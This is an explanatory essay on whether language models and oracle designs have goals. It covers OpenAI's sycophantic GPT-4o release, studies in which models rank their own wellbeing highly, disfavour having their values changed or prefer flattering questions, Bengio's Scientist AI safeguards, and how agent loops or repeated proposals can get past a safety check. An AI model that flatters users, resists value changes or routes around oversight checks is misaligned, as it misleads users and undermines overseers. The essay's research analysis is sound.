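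OpenAI also relied on users' approval when it decided to launch the new model. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the launch checks tested for flattery, and OpenAI went ahead. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to let such concerns block a launch even when the metrics look good.

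A company that tries out several models and keeps the popular ones does by hand roughly what population-based training does automatically. OpenAI's trials also tracked usage patterns, so a model that made people come back more often could win a trial even if its training never rewarded that. Han and colleagues recommended a related check that would block any new model with a lower predicted rate of hearts, alongside checks for helpfulness and safety. As with Kenton and colleagues' thermostat, the makers may adapt to what users like while the finished model does not.

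Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the company had deployed a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". The evidence doesn't establish that the model had goals. It suggests that training favoured answers people liked, which doesn't require the model to prefer anything, though whether language models have stable preferences is a separate question. Users are affected in much the same way with or without goals in the model, because agreement that training selected for its appeal is just as tempting to believe.

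OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said the company would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. This could help, since people may come to regret advice that pleased them at the time. But it also makes a model's reward depend on how its users change, and that incentive led Carroll and colleagues' long-run ranker to shift its users' tastes. It is also unclear whether a longer view would favour less flattery. At Meta, Han and colleagues found that new users who gave hearts to a larger share of replies on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot in their second week. This is only a correlation, and people who like a chatbot will naturally do both. Still, a company that rewarded its model for bringing people back might get more of the same bubbly tone.

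## Language models, trained to predict and asked to choose

Before developers train a chatbot on ratings, they train it to predict text. They cut documents into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model gives a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss on a document is

$$L = -\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where *x*ₜ is the token that the author actually wrote at position *t*. If "The bridge is" continues with "closed" in 70% of documents and "open" in the rest, a model that gives "closed" a probability of 70% has an expected loss of 0.61, and one that gives it 90% has 0.76. Like the Brier loss, this is a strictly proper scoring rule.

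During training, a language model predicts the next word of a document that is already written, so its prediction can't change that word, unlike a forecast of a bank run, which can cause the run. The model also can't gain by making later words easier to predict, because its context is always the author's text rather than its own predictions. The objective therefore rewards only matching existing text, much as the counterfactual oracle earns rewards only for answers that nobody reads. (A model's output can slightly affect later training when developers train a new model on web pages that an older one wrote.) The trained model needn't pursue even this objective. It can compute probabilities as a calculator computes sums, while a separate routine samples a token, adds it to the text and repeats.

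In later training, developers reward useful answers. The reward may depend on whether computer code passes its tests, on a prediction of users' ratings, or on the results of a whole series of actions in a long task. A reward that predicts ratings is an if-shown score, because it covers users' reactions to the answer. The trained model may not pursue the reward here either, since it may have learned habits that earned reward in training. But this stage selects outputs by their effects, so it is more likely than prediction to produce a driving utility function.

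### A predictor that imitates agents

Janus published *Simulators* in September 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. It compares a text predictor to the laws of physics, which govern people with opposite goals, as well as rocks, without favouring any of them. A predictor can likewise continue a salesman's pitch or a table of rainfall. The rule that produces the salesman's words doesn't need a goal, even though the salesman in the text has one. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, writers had spent the 2010s arguing over which of several AI designs was safest, and Janus claimed that models like GPT fit none of those designs.

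On this view, a language model ranks options the way it predicts the text's author would. It may put the coast road first if a request for the best route reads like the start of a travel blog, or the toll road if the request reads like a delivery firm's manual. The model does not search for the best route or for the list that readers will like most.

A predictor without goals can still produce text by an author who has them. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) discusses using predictors to generate plans for reducing the risk from AI, and warns that asking for more means conditioning on something less likely, which adds to the danger from what the model simulates. An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the model thinks that a malign superintelligence wrote 1% of recent research papers. If one human paper in 10,000 contains a working cure for a certain disease, and one in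 ten of the AI's papers does, then a prompt that begins such a paper makes the AI its likely author:

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.1}{0.01 \times 0.1 + 0.99 \times 0.0001} \approx 0.91$$

A prompt for an ordinary paper would leave the probability near 1%. The 2023 paper still argued that conditioning on a good outcome could do much better than hoping for one, mainly when the model assigns a fairly low probability to such an AI existing. It also listed the possibility that the supposed predictor is a deceptive agent.

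Reinforcement learning makes this picture less accurate by degrees. In a common method, developers reward good answers but penalise the model for moving away from the original predictor. The best trade-off gives each answer *y* a probability of

$$p_{\text{new}}(y) \propto p_{\text{old}}(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

where *R* is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original predictor would write the dense page about the bridges 60% of the time and the smooth page 40%, and their ratings are 6 and 8. With β at 1, the trained model still writes the dense page 17% of the time, so it resembles a predictor with a bias. With β at 0.25, it writes the dense page about once in 2,000 attempts. It now behaves almost exactly like the bridge oracle, although it may never compare ratings when it answers.

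Developers now also train models with reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning and on tasks with tools, which can favour answers that hardly any human author would have written. So the 2022 account fits today's models much less well than the ones Janus wrote about. Imitation still explains part of what today's models do. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) told models they were either "world-class" or merely "skilled" at a writing task. Excluding ties, blind judges preferred the "world-class" writer's work in 61% of comparisons, although the model and the task were the same.

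### A utility function fitted to forced choices

If a model only imitated whichever author a prompt suggested, its choices might be a jumble of different people's opinions. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether a single utility function could summarise a model's choices. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty or an asteroid hitting the Earth. They showed 23 chat models two outcomes at a time, asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and accepted only "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times and presented every pair in both orders.

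Because models don't always give the same answer, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a Thurstonian model, a statistical model in which the utility of each outcome varies around an average μ with variance σ². The probability that the language model picks *x* over *y* is then

$$\Pr(\text{picks } x) = \Phi(d), \qquad d = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}$$

Here *d* is the gap between the two averages relative to how much the utilities vary, and Φ turns a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If *x* averages 1, *y* averages 0 and both variances are 0.5, the language model should pick *x* 84% of the time. The researchers fitted the averages and variances to some of the choices and checked how well they predicted the others.

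Larger models were more decisive, and the fitted utilities predicted their choices better. They also had fewer circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triplets were circular. The utility that larger models assigned to a gamble was closer to the average utility of its possible results, weighted by probability, as the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem requires. Simple probes could also predict the utilities from a model's internal activity, and did so better in larger models. This shows that the information is present inside the model, but not that the model uses it to choose.

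Some of the values were unpleasant. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and about ten Christian lives for one atheist's. It also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Most models had similar, left-leaning political preferences. Larger models ranked gaining power by force lower, but they also ranked having their values changed lower. Mazeika and colleagues noted that this last result didn't mean that current models actively resist such changes.

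The exchange rates need some care. To get them, the researchers fitted a curve for the utility of saving *N* people from country X:

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

If two countries have the same *a*, then *N*₁ lives from the first are worth as much as *N*₂ from the second when *N*₁/*N*₂ = exp((*b*₂ − *b*₁)/*a*). When a model's choices depend little on the number of lives, *a* is small, and even a mild preference between countries produces a large exchange rate. For example, if *a* is 0.2 and the gap between the *b*s is 0.46, the rate is ten to one. But if the two variances add up to 1, the same model would save one person from the favoured country over one from the other only 68% of the time. These aren't GPT-4o's numbers, but they show that a rate of ten to one doesn't require a strong preference between nationalities.

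### What happens when models may decline to choose

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the ranking of countries depended on forcing the model to choose. They gave GPT-4o pairs from the same 11 countries and asked it to rate its preference on a scale. It favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no middle option, but chose "no preference" for every pair on a five-point scale that included one.

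They also found that trivial changes affected other answers. Reversing the order of the options in an opinion survey, or asking for the text of an answer instead of its number, often shifted models' answers by more than people's answers typically differ between countries. Asking models for reasons before a rating changed how they judged cover letters written in different cultural tones.

Mazeika and colleagues had tested for some of this. The utilities they measured stayed much the same when they translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options or put the question after a long software log. But all these tests required a choice between two options. They also found that some models always answer "A", or always "B", when neither outcome clearly wins, and argued that this is how a model expresses indifference when it has no other way to do so. Averaging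 over both orders turns such answers into a 50–50 split. A model with no leaning between countries should therefore have rated them equally, and GPT-4o didn't. The most natural reading of both studies is that GPT-4o has a fairly consistent leaning that is too weak to show when it can answer that lives are equal.

*Mind the Gap* (2026) repeated the neutral-option test on 24 models. When the models could answer "equal" or "it depends", they did so on 48.2% to 100% of questions about stated preferences. "It depends" may sometimes be a sensible answer to a hard moral question rather than a sign of indifference. But we can't learn from either answer which outcome a model ranks higher, so forced choices can make preferences look more complete than they are.

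The basic finding of consistency has held up better. Zhou and Ackerman fitted utilities to the choices of seven newer models about religions, animals, countries and policies, and these utilities predicted 94% of held-out choices. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, tested 20 models and made them carry out whichever task they picked. More capable models again had fewer circular preferences when they chose between questions to answer. But some models strongly favoured whichever option was in a certain position. Without those models, the trend weakened for questions and was no longer statistically significant for occupational tasks.

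### Choosing an outcome and working for it

A model can rank outcomes consistently without doing anything to bring them about. To act on its ranking, it would also have to recognise that its output could affect which outcome occurs, and choose its output accordingly. Zhou and Ackerman tested whether models do this when writing essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. They told each model that it was in a competition and that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its entry won. The outcome was near the top of that model's own fitted ranking in one version of the prompt and near the bottom in the other. Language model judges then compared the two pieces without knowing which prompt had produced each one.

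| Comparison | How often judges preferred the first version, ties excluded |
|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause against no cause | 40.5% |

The first result, from 8,400 pairs, is indistinguishable from chance. A larger gap in utility didn't help, and models wrote no better essays when 1,000 lives were at stake than when nothing was. Letting them reason before writing made no difference either. They could have done better, because a simple appeal for effort improved their essays.

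This is good evidence that the fitted utilities didn't drive the writing, but the models may still have goals, since they may have treated the sponsor as part of a story. Zhou and Ackerman also couldn't afford to test the most advanced models. They describe an earlier study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

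The last row shows that a stated consequence can affect a model's work. Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, removed outright refusals, and found that the remaining work was worse. The models may have written badly to keep a harmful project from winning, or they may have learned to be brief and cautious around harmful subjects, without considering who would win. The experiment can't separate these explanations. The researchers could test them by keeping the same harmful cause but having the sponsor fund it only if the entry lost. A model trying to stop the project would then write well.

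In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a choice did have a small consequence, because the model had to do the task it picked. Models chose the shorter version of a task more often when the task was tedious, such as sorting words, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. They also avoided questions whose honest answer the user wouldn't want to hear, which the researchers call covert sycophancy. The effect was 310 points on the Elo scale used in chess, so a model would pick such a question over an otherwise similar one about 14% of the time.

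Gwern worried that an oracle might manipulate its users into asking easy questions. These models chose easier or more pleasant work when researchers offered it, but the experiments didn't test whether they would steer anyone toward it. Wang and colleagues argue that nobody deliberately trained many of these preferences, and that an aversion to tedium even conflicts with being a helpful assistant. They may be right, but they had no access to the original predictors, so they couldn't check where the preferences came from. One of the strongest preferences was for questions the researchers had built from the models' own free writing. A model might pick such a question only because it resembles text the model readily produces.

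### How much of its ability a model uses

A separate line of research gives models a goal and measures how hard they work for it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, wanted to distinguish a model that can't do a task from one that doesn't fully try. Their score is

$$\text{GD} = \frac{\text{actual result} - \text{random result}}{\text{result with full use of its abilities} - \text{random result}}$$

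A score of 1 means the model did as well as its abilities allow, even if it did the task badly. Unlike this score, MacDermott and colleagues' measure doesn't take a model's abilities into account.

In one task, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm high. The model can measure the blocks as often as it likes, but each reading has a typical error of 10%. With four blocks to choose from, a random pair averages 15 cm and the tallest pair averages 17 cm. The researchers first test how accurately the model measures a single block when that is its only task, then simulate how well it would choose with that accuracy. The score is the model's actual gain over a random pair divided by the simulated gain. If the simulated towers average 16.8 cm and the real ones 16.35 cm, the score is 1.35/1.8, or 0.75.

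Everitt and colleagues tested eight models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All eight took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Most models fell short of a full score on at least some tasks, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but its results stayed well below what its abilities allowed. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, including one where a tower collapsed and the model could rebuild it or give up. This suggests that the score reflects a fairly general property of a model.

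The score depends on the assumption that a model tries harder on small tasks than on large ones. It also measures only how well a model pursues the goal in the prompt. A model that stops measuring early may be following a habit from training, such as keeping its answers short. These models are also old, so their scores are weak evidence of how hard current ones work.

Newer evidence is less direct. Wang and colleagues gave models "free time" with a command line and a web browser but no task. More capable models used the tools more and explored more topics. Claude Opus 4.6 often drew mathematical patterns, while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news. This doesn't show a lasting aim, since each session ended after at most ten turns. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also argues against relying on task scores alone. As systems become more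 capable, one with the wrong goal might still do its tasks well because good behaviour is useful to it.

### A model that is asked only to rank

A model's own preferences have much more room to affect a ranking of relief projects by importance than a ranking of bridge designs by how long they will last. If the model favors some countries over others, that could change the order of the relief projects even if the model does nothing to get any of them funded. Users can reduce this effect by stating the standard for the ranking, allowing ties and asking again with the options in a different order.

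They could also ask the model to work out the standard, which is what the first line of Karnofsky's program was supposed to do. Some software agents now ask a language model how much a person would pay for different things and build a utility function from the answers. But Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* that no single utility function could faithfully summarise such answers. Suppose a model estimates that a tenant would pay $1,300 a month for a flat with a balcony and $1,500 for one with a garden, but also that she would pay $350 extra to swap the balcony for the garden. If the garden flat costs $300 more, the first two estimates rank the balcony flat higher, but the third ranks the garden flat higher. The inconsistency is in the model's estimates of the tenant's preferences, not in its own goals, but it can still put the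 wrong flat first.

None of these experiments tested whether a model changes a ranking because of how readers will use it. Researchers could adapt Kenton and colleagues' test to the bridge question by telling the model in one trial that the city will build whichever design it lists first, and in another that nobody will read the list. If the order changed, the model would be responding to the described use of its list, though not necessarily aiming at a particular result. An unchanged order could mean that the model has no such aim, or that it didn't believe what the prompt said about the readers.

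## Scientist AI, a design meant to have no goals

Language models can pick up goals, or habits that look like goals, from the people whose writing they imitate and from the rewards in later training. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed a system that would avoid both sources by learning only to explain data and to estimate how probable an answer is. They named it Scientist AI, after an idealised scientist who tries to understand the world and has no stake in changing it. They noted that it resembles earlier oracle designs.

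### Theories first, then answers

Scientist AI has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data, each of them a set of statements about what causes what. An inference machine then takes a question *X* and a possible answer *Y*, and returns the probability of *Y*. In symbols, the system weighs the theories and averages their predictions:

$$P(T \mid D) \propto 2^{-\ell(T)}\,P(D \mid T), \qquad P(Y \mid X, D) = \sum_T P(T \mid D)\,P(Y \mid X, T)$$

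Here *D* is the data and ℓ(*T*) is the length of theory *T* in bits. A theory gains weight if it makes the data probable and, as in AIXI, if it is short.

Suppose a bridge has cracks. One theory is that heavy trucks caused them, and another is that trucks and frost caused them together. The second theory takes two more bits to state, so it starts with a quarter of the first's weight, but the observed cracks are four times as probable under it, so the two end up with equal weight. An engineer asks whether the bridge will need major repairs within ten years if the city bans trucks. The chance is 10% under the first theory and 50% under the second, so the system answers 30%. Ordinary training doesn't penalise a network for putting all its weight on one of two equally good theories, so an ordinary network might confidently answer 10%.

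No computer can add up every possible theory, so the inference machine is a neural network that approximates the sum. Bengio and colleagues plan to train it largely on examples that the world model generates. More computing power should then bring its answers closer to the correct probabilities, even if nobody collects more data. They compare this with Go, where the rules fit on one page of code but playing well takes a large network. But people know the rules of Go exactly, whereas the world model has to learn its rules from data. If it learns the wrong ones, more computing power brings the inference machine closer to the wrong answers. Researchers had also tried these methods only on short theories in particular domains.

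The full design is a long-term plan. In the short term, Bengio and colleagues want to fine-tune existing language models to estimate risks, which would keep any goals those models have picked up from human text.

### How goals might get in anyway

Bengio and colleagues think an agent is dangerous only if it has intelligence, ways to act on the world, and goals. Scientist AI would have the intelligence, but it could act only by giving probabilities, and its designers would try to keep it free of goals.

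They call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another when everything else is equal. A chess program, for example, prefers winning to losing. A classifier that learns to report accurate probabilities has no such preference, but they say it would have one if its designers gave one class, such as cats, twice the weight of another. This definition covers more than systems with a driving utility function. The lopsided classifier chooses "cat" too often, but it doesn't compare the consequences of each label, so it would continue even if that started to have terrible effects.

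They also grant that an oracle may count as an agent, because its answers affect the world through the people who act on them. The oracle might make the world more predictable in order to improve its long-run accuracy, or it might choose among self-fulfilling forecasts. They describe five safeguards against this, and each depends on an assumption that could fail.

The most important safeguard is a fixed training objective. An agent that maximises reward can raise its score by changing the world, but Scientist AI can raise its score only by changing its own parameters to fit a fixed set of data. This assumes that developers never let the effects of its answers back into training. If they released five versions and kept the one whose forecasts came true most often, they might keep one whose forecasts caused the bank runs they predicted. A fixed objective removes the reward for having a goal,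 but it doesn't prove that one won't arise by accident.

Every question should also have a single correct answer, so the network can't choose between answers based on their effects. The exception is a question that assumes something impossible, such as that the city both banned trucks last year and didn't. If *X* is impossible, the probability of *Y* given *X*, which is P(*X* and *Y*)/P(*X*), becomes zero over zero, and any number satisfies the training objective. This safeguard therefore depends on questions being consistent. It also depends on training getting very close to the correct answer, because even small errors can matter. If a safety check blocks actions with a 5% chance of harm or more, a network that reports 4.9% instead of 5.1% lets an action through, though that error adds only 0.000004 to the Brier loss.

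Users can also ask what would happen if nobody read the answer, as with the counterfactual oracle. If that imagined situation doesn't fit what the system has learned about the world, the system may have to divide by zero again. Bengio and colleagues suggest running a second copy to estimate whether showing the first copy's answer would cause harm. The second copy can only recommend withholding the answer, not change it.

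Scientist AI keeps no memory between questions, so the same question always gets the same answer. The lack of memory should make it harder for the system to pursue a lasting aim or learn about its own situation. But if an engineer pastes last week's answers into today's question, the system has a record of what it did. Bengio and colleagues recommend leaving the AI itself out of questions where possible, and otherwise telling it to assume that it has no effect on the world.

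The fifth safeguard is meant to keep hidden goals out of the theories themselves. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, warned in 2016 that a theory might explain the data well and also contain a hidden goal. Bengio and colleagues reply that a goal makes a theory longer, and longer theories get less weight. Ten extra bits cut a theory's weight by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and a complicated plan would need many more. Planning would also use computing power that the network needs for its predictions. This argument is convincing if the goal doesn't make the theory more accurate. If it does, a small improvement can offset the penalty. A theory that made each of 1,000 observations 0.7% more probable would make up for ten bits. Bengio and colleagues think a hidden goal would make predictions worse, but say the problem needs more research.

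### Training that ignores consequences

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) turns the proposal into a list of formal requirements. In this version, a Predictor estimates probabilities and an Explainer suggests statements that might explain the evidence. The Predictor can answer directly, or rate the Explainer's statements and average over them.

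Before training, another program sorts the data into facts and claims. A direct measurement or a proven theorem counts as a fact. The program records almost everything else as something that somebody said. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company's statement that its product is safe, where the data would record only that the company said so. A language model would learn to continue the company's text. In this design, the Explainer must include "the product is safe" among the possible reasons why the company made the statement, and the Predictor must estimate how likely the product is to be safe.

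This only helps if the Predictor interprets "the product is safe" literally. Outside science and mathematics, most of the training data would be claims, so the Predictor might take the sentence to mean that people would call the product safe, and it would be imitating people again. Bengio and colleagues argue that training should favor the literal meaning because it explains more of the evidence, including accident reports and complaints. They list this as an assumption for engineers to test, for example by checking whether answers stay the same when someone paraphrases or translates a question. They don't provide a finished program for sorting the data.

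The Predictor's probabilities should also be consistent with one another, and researchers can already test existing models for this. If a model gives the frost theory a 50% chance, and puts the chance of repairs at 50% if that theory is right and 10% if it is wrong, then it should put the overall chance of repairs at 30% when asked directly. *Latent Coherence* (2026) examines whether frontier language models, without special training for it, are consistent in this way when they have to infer the explanation from evidence. Such a test measures the quality of a model's reasoning but can't detect goals, because a forecaster that prefers bank runs for their predictability could pass it.

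Consequence-invariant training is the requirement that concerns goals. Developers may penalise the Predictor for giving the wrong probability of a future event, but not for the events that its answers bring about. They also can't choose between trained versions by how well each version's forecasts did after release. This would rule out the copying step that led Krueger and colleagues' programs to make sacrifices for later rewards, and the trials in which OpenAI tracked how people used each model. Developers may include later observations in the training data for a new Predictor. Over several generations, this would resemble the retraining that Perdomo and colleagues studied, which can settle on a self-fulfilling forecast without searching for one.

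Bengio and colleagues illustrate the formal definition with a number that moves one step left or right at a time along the number line. The Predictor publishes the probability that the next step will go right, and any value it publishes between 25% and 75% becomes the actual probability. A forecaster could therefore steer the number to 5 by announcing 75% whenever the number is below 5 and 25% whenever it is above, and all its forecasts would be accurate.

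Nothing in the data distinguishes left from right in this example. If *f*(*z*) is the forecast at position *z*, a consequence-invariant Predictor must therefore satisfy

$$f(-z) = 1 - f(z)$$

If it announces 75% at +3, it has to announce 25% at −3. That pushes the number away from +5, so it can't steer toward +5 from both positions. It could still steer toward 0, because 0 is its own mirror image.

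The rule therefore protects people only as far as the world has such symmetries, and Bengio and colleagues don't analyse how many it has. A bank failing and a bank surviving are hardly symmetric outcomes, so the rule may offer little protection in that case. The rule also applies to the training process and not to the finished Predictor, which can break the symmetry by making more errors on one side. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it would be difficult to check the rule by watching what a Predictor does.

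### The chance of a dangerous Predictor

Training that never rewards a goal might still produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues count a Predictor as dangerous if using it, even behind a safety check, would raise the odds of some specified harm by more than a set amount. They sort all possible Predictors into bands by how well they score in training, and prove that

$$\Pr(\text{training produces a dangerous Predictor}) \le C \times R$$

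*R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training begins, and *C* is the most by which training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were a thousand, the risk would be at most one in a million. The proof takes only a few lines if *C* is assumed to have a limit, but it is difficult to show that the two numbers are small.

They expect *R* to be small because the theorem is about harms that need many coordinated errors or very large errors. Suppose a plan has 20 steps, and the Predictor has a 1% chance of missing the danger in each. If the errors are independent, the chance that it misses all 20 is 10⁻⁴⁰. But errors can have a common cause. If all 20 steps are orders from one laboratory, a Predictor that wrongly classifies the laboratory as trustworthy might approve every order, and the chance of that could be close to 1%. So *R* depends heavily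 on how many serious harms could follow from a single false belief.

They expect *C* to be small because nothing in the training directly rewards dangerous Predictors, which is a good reason to think training won't search for them. However, a randomly initialised network almost never predicts anything well, so training has to find networks that were extremely rare at the start. Training may also make some kinds of error much more common among the networks it finds, and nobody can tell from the theorem whether those include the dangerous kinds.

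The theorem also measures danger by what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the data. So the guarantee doesn't cover harm from a new toxin that even an ideal reasoner couldn't recognise from the data. It doesn't cover deliberate misuse or interactions between several Predictors either.

### A short loop around the oracle

Suppose the Predictor works as its designers hope and has no goals. Someone could still build an agent out of it. In May 2011 Tallinn described a trivial "master" program that repeatedly asks an oracle which data to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in Earth's atmosphere. With a record of results added, the program might run:

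```
repeat:
    message = oracle("Given RECORD, what should I send next to achieve GOAL?")
    send(message)
    add what happened to RECORD
```

The oracle answers one question at a time and remembers nothing, while the loop supplies the goal and the memory. If an administrator blocks a message, the block goes into the record, and the oracle's next answer may be a way around it. The whole system is an agent by Kenton and colleagues' criterion because it adapts when its actions have different effects, even though the oracle's rule for turning questions into answers hasn't changed.

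Karnofsky and Tallinn disagreed at first about how likely this was. Karnofsky wrote that connecting Google Maps to a car's controls was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". Ten days later, Tallinn asked whether it would be trivial to add such a loop to his program, and Karnofsky replied, "Probably though not definitely." Karnofsky doubted that a program limited to sending data would achieve as much as a healthy person with plenty of money, but he thought the arguments that it would find a way were probably correct.

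This concession doesn't contradict his claim that a tool has no goals, since the loop is a separate program with a goal that somebody wrote into it. But the tool's lack of goals doesn't show that the system around it is safe. Bengio and colleagues similarly conceded in 2025 that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent, perhaps unintentionally, by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to achieve a goal and then doing it. They also warned that a system that samples plans likely to succeed might behave much like one that maximises a reward.

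People can also create a feedback loop without writing any code. As Gwern points out, so many drivers follow Google Maps that its directions change the traffic, which its next directions must then account for. This loop can make a neighbourhood's roads worse even though no part of it compares possible futures for the neighbourhood, so feedback alone doesn't make a system an agent. Tallinn's loop is an agent because each step is a query about which action will best achieve the goal.

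### Why people build the loop

Tallinn also expected competition to favour such loops, since rival groups would want to reduce the time their machines spent waiting for people. Gwern developed this into a general argument in 2016. He used Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a process gains when only part of it gets faster. If people account for a share *h* of the time and the machine's part becomes *k* times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

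$$\frac{1}{h + (1-h)/k}$$

If people account for half the time a process takes, making the machine 100 times faster makes the whole process only 1.98 times faster. Even a much faster machine can't make the process more than twice as fast unless people speed up too. Gwern thought this limit would be a crippling disadvantage in high-speed trading.

People may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most moves and used the computer to catch blunders. According to Gwern, by around 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

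The argument is much weaker where human involvement takes up little of the total time. If a drug trial lasts two years and doctors spend a week reviewing the AI's proposal, removing the review saves about 1% of the time. Gwern expected regulation and fear of disasters to slow the adoption of agents in some areas, though he thought the pressure to adopt them would always exist. He cites Drexler's opposing view that narrow tools will win economically despite the benefits of agency.

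Gwern also argues that agents learn better, because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose an engineer wants to know the load at which a type of cable breaks, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 kilograms. To find it to within a kilogram, she needs about 1,000 tests if she fixes all the loads in advance, but only ten if she chooses each load after seeing the last result, because she can then halve the range every time. Gwern adds that an agent can always choose to only answer questions, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

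But many of his examples are choices about computing, such as which part of a picture to examine or how long to work on a problem. These choices, like the theorem prover's choice between two methods, require no goals about the world outside the computer. The examples show that a program benefits from making choices, but not that it benefits from having goals about the world.

Bengio and colleagues would also leave the experiments to people. A separate program would suggest experiments likely to reduce uncertainty about which theory is right. For the cracked bridge, it might suggest heating one section through the winter, since the frost theory predicts fewer new cracks there and the truck theory predicts no difference. The program would rank experiments by their if-carried-out score, which here measures how much information each would provide. This recovers much of the advantage of choosing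 one's data, but it could be slow because people would have to run the experiments. The program might also suggest tampering with the source of the information, and Bengio and colleagues propose to exclude such options.

AlphaGo, the program that became better than any human at Go, first learned from human games and then improved by playing against itself. Gwern takes this as evidence that acting beats passive learning, while Bengio and colleagues take it as evidence for training on examples generated from a model of the world. Both descriptions are accurate, because AlphaGo chose its moves to win but made them in a simulation whose rules were fully known. It is therefore weak evidence about a system that must learn how the real world works, whether as an agent or as a tool.

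Some developers already use AI for work that goes far beyond answering a single question. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) mentions AI runs that translated a 500,000-line software project into another programming language in under two weeks, and that autonomously found, confirmed and drafted fixes for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. These are showcase examples and don't measure how common such runs are, but they do show why people stop checking every step. Just reading the 500,000 lines, at one line per second for eight hours a day, would take a person more than 17 days.

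Genewein and colleagues estimate that, if trends continue, the computing cost of a fixed AI task will fall at least fourfold each year. They expect the tasks that still need people to become bottlenecks, increasing the pressure to automate them too. Suppose a job costs $1,000 in computing and $100 in human review. At a fourfold yearly fall, the computing would cost about $1 after five years, and review would rise from 9% of the total to 99%. They also note that in contests such as cyber-defence, falling costs give both attackers and defenders a reason to use more AI.

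### A system with goals and a part without

Scientist AI's designers expect people to build agents anyway, and propose to use the Predictor to check them. Before the system acts or releases an answer, the Predictor estimates the probability of a specified harm *H* in each case. For an answer, Bengio and colleagues would have the system withhold it if

$$\operatorname{logit} P(H \mid \text{release}) - \operatorname{logit} P(H \mid \text{withhold}) \ge \alpha, \qquad \operatorname{logit} p = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

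where the designers choose α. A rise in the chance of harm from 1% to 2% counts as about 0.7, and so does a rise from one in a million to two in a million. The check therefore responds to relative increases, even when the harm remains very unlikely.

Bengio and colleagues would also handle self-fulfilling forecasts in the code around the Predictor, which they call the scaffold. For the newspaper's bank, the Predictor would predict that publishing 99% leads to a run and publishing 2% leads to calm. The scaffold could then publish 2% because its designers had programmed it to choose the less harmful forecast. The system as a whole would be choosing its output for its effect on readers. Bengio and colleagues accept this, but want every such choice to follow explicit rules that people can inspect.

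So they claim that the Predictor adds no goals of its own to those that people wrote into the scaffold, not that the whole system has none. This is still valuable, because a Predictor with no stake in a plan has no reason to hide the danger if someone asks whether the next step will hurt anyone. *AI Safety* similarly treats the design of the Predictor and safety measures for the whole system as complementary.

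The check has to withstand the agent it is checking, so Bengio and colleagues' 2025 proposal required the checker to be at least as capable as that agent. Somebody also has to specify *H*. The 2026 paper concedes that a definition of harm good enough to withstand optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem of getting an AI to do what people intend. Bengio and colleagues reply that *H* doesn't have to be perfect, because they use it only to check actions and never to train the Predictor.

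That helps to keep goals out of the Predictor, but a loop that keeps proposing plans can still get a harmful one approved. Suppose the Predictor wrongly approves one in 1,000 harmful plans, and its errors on different plans are independent. A loop that proposes a new harmful plan after every refusal has a 63% chance of getting one approved within 1,000 attempts. This can happen even if neither the Predictor nor the program that proposes the plans has a goal. Designers could make the loop stop and call a person after a few refusals, but this would sacrifice some of the speed that led them to automate the check.
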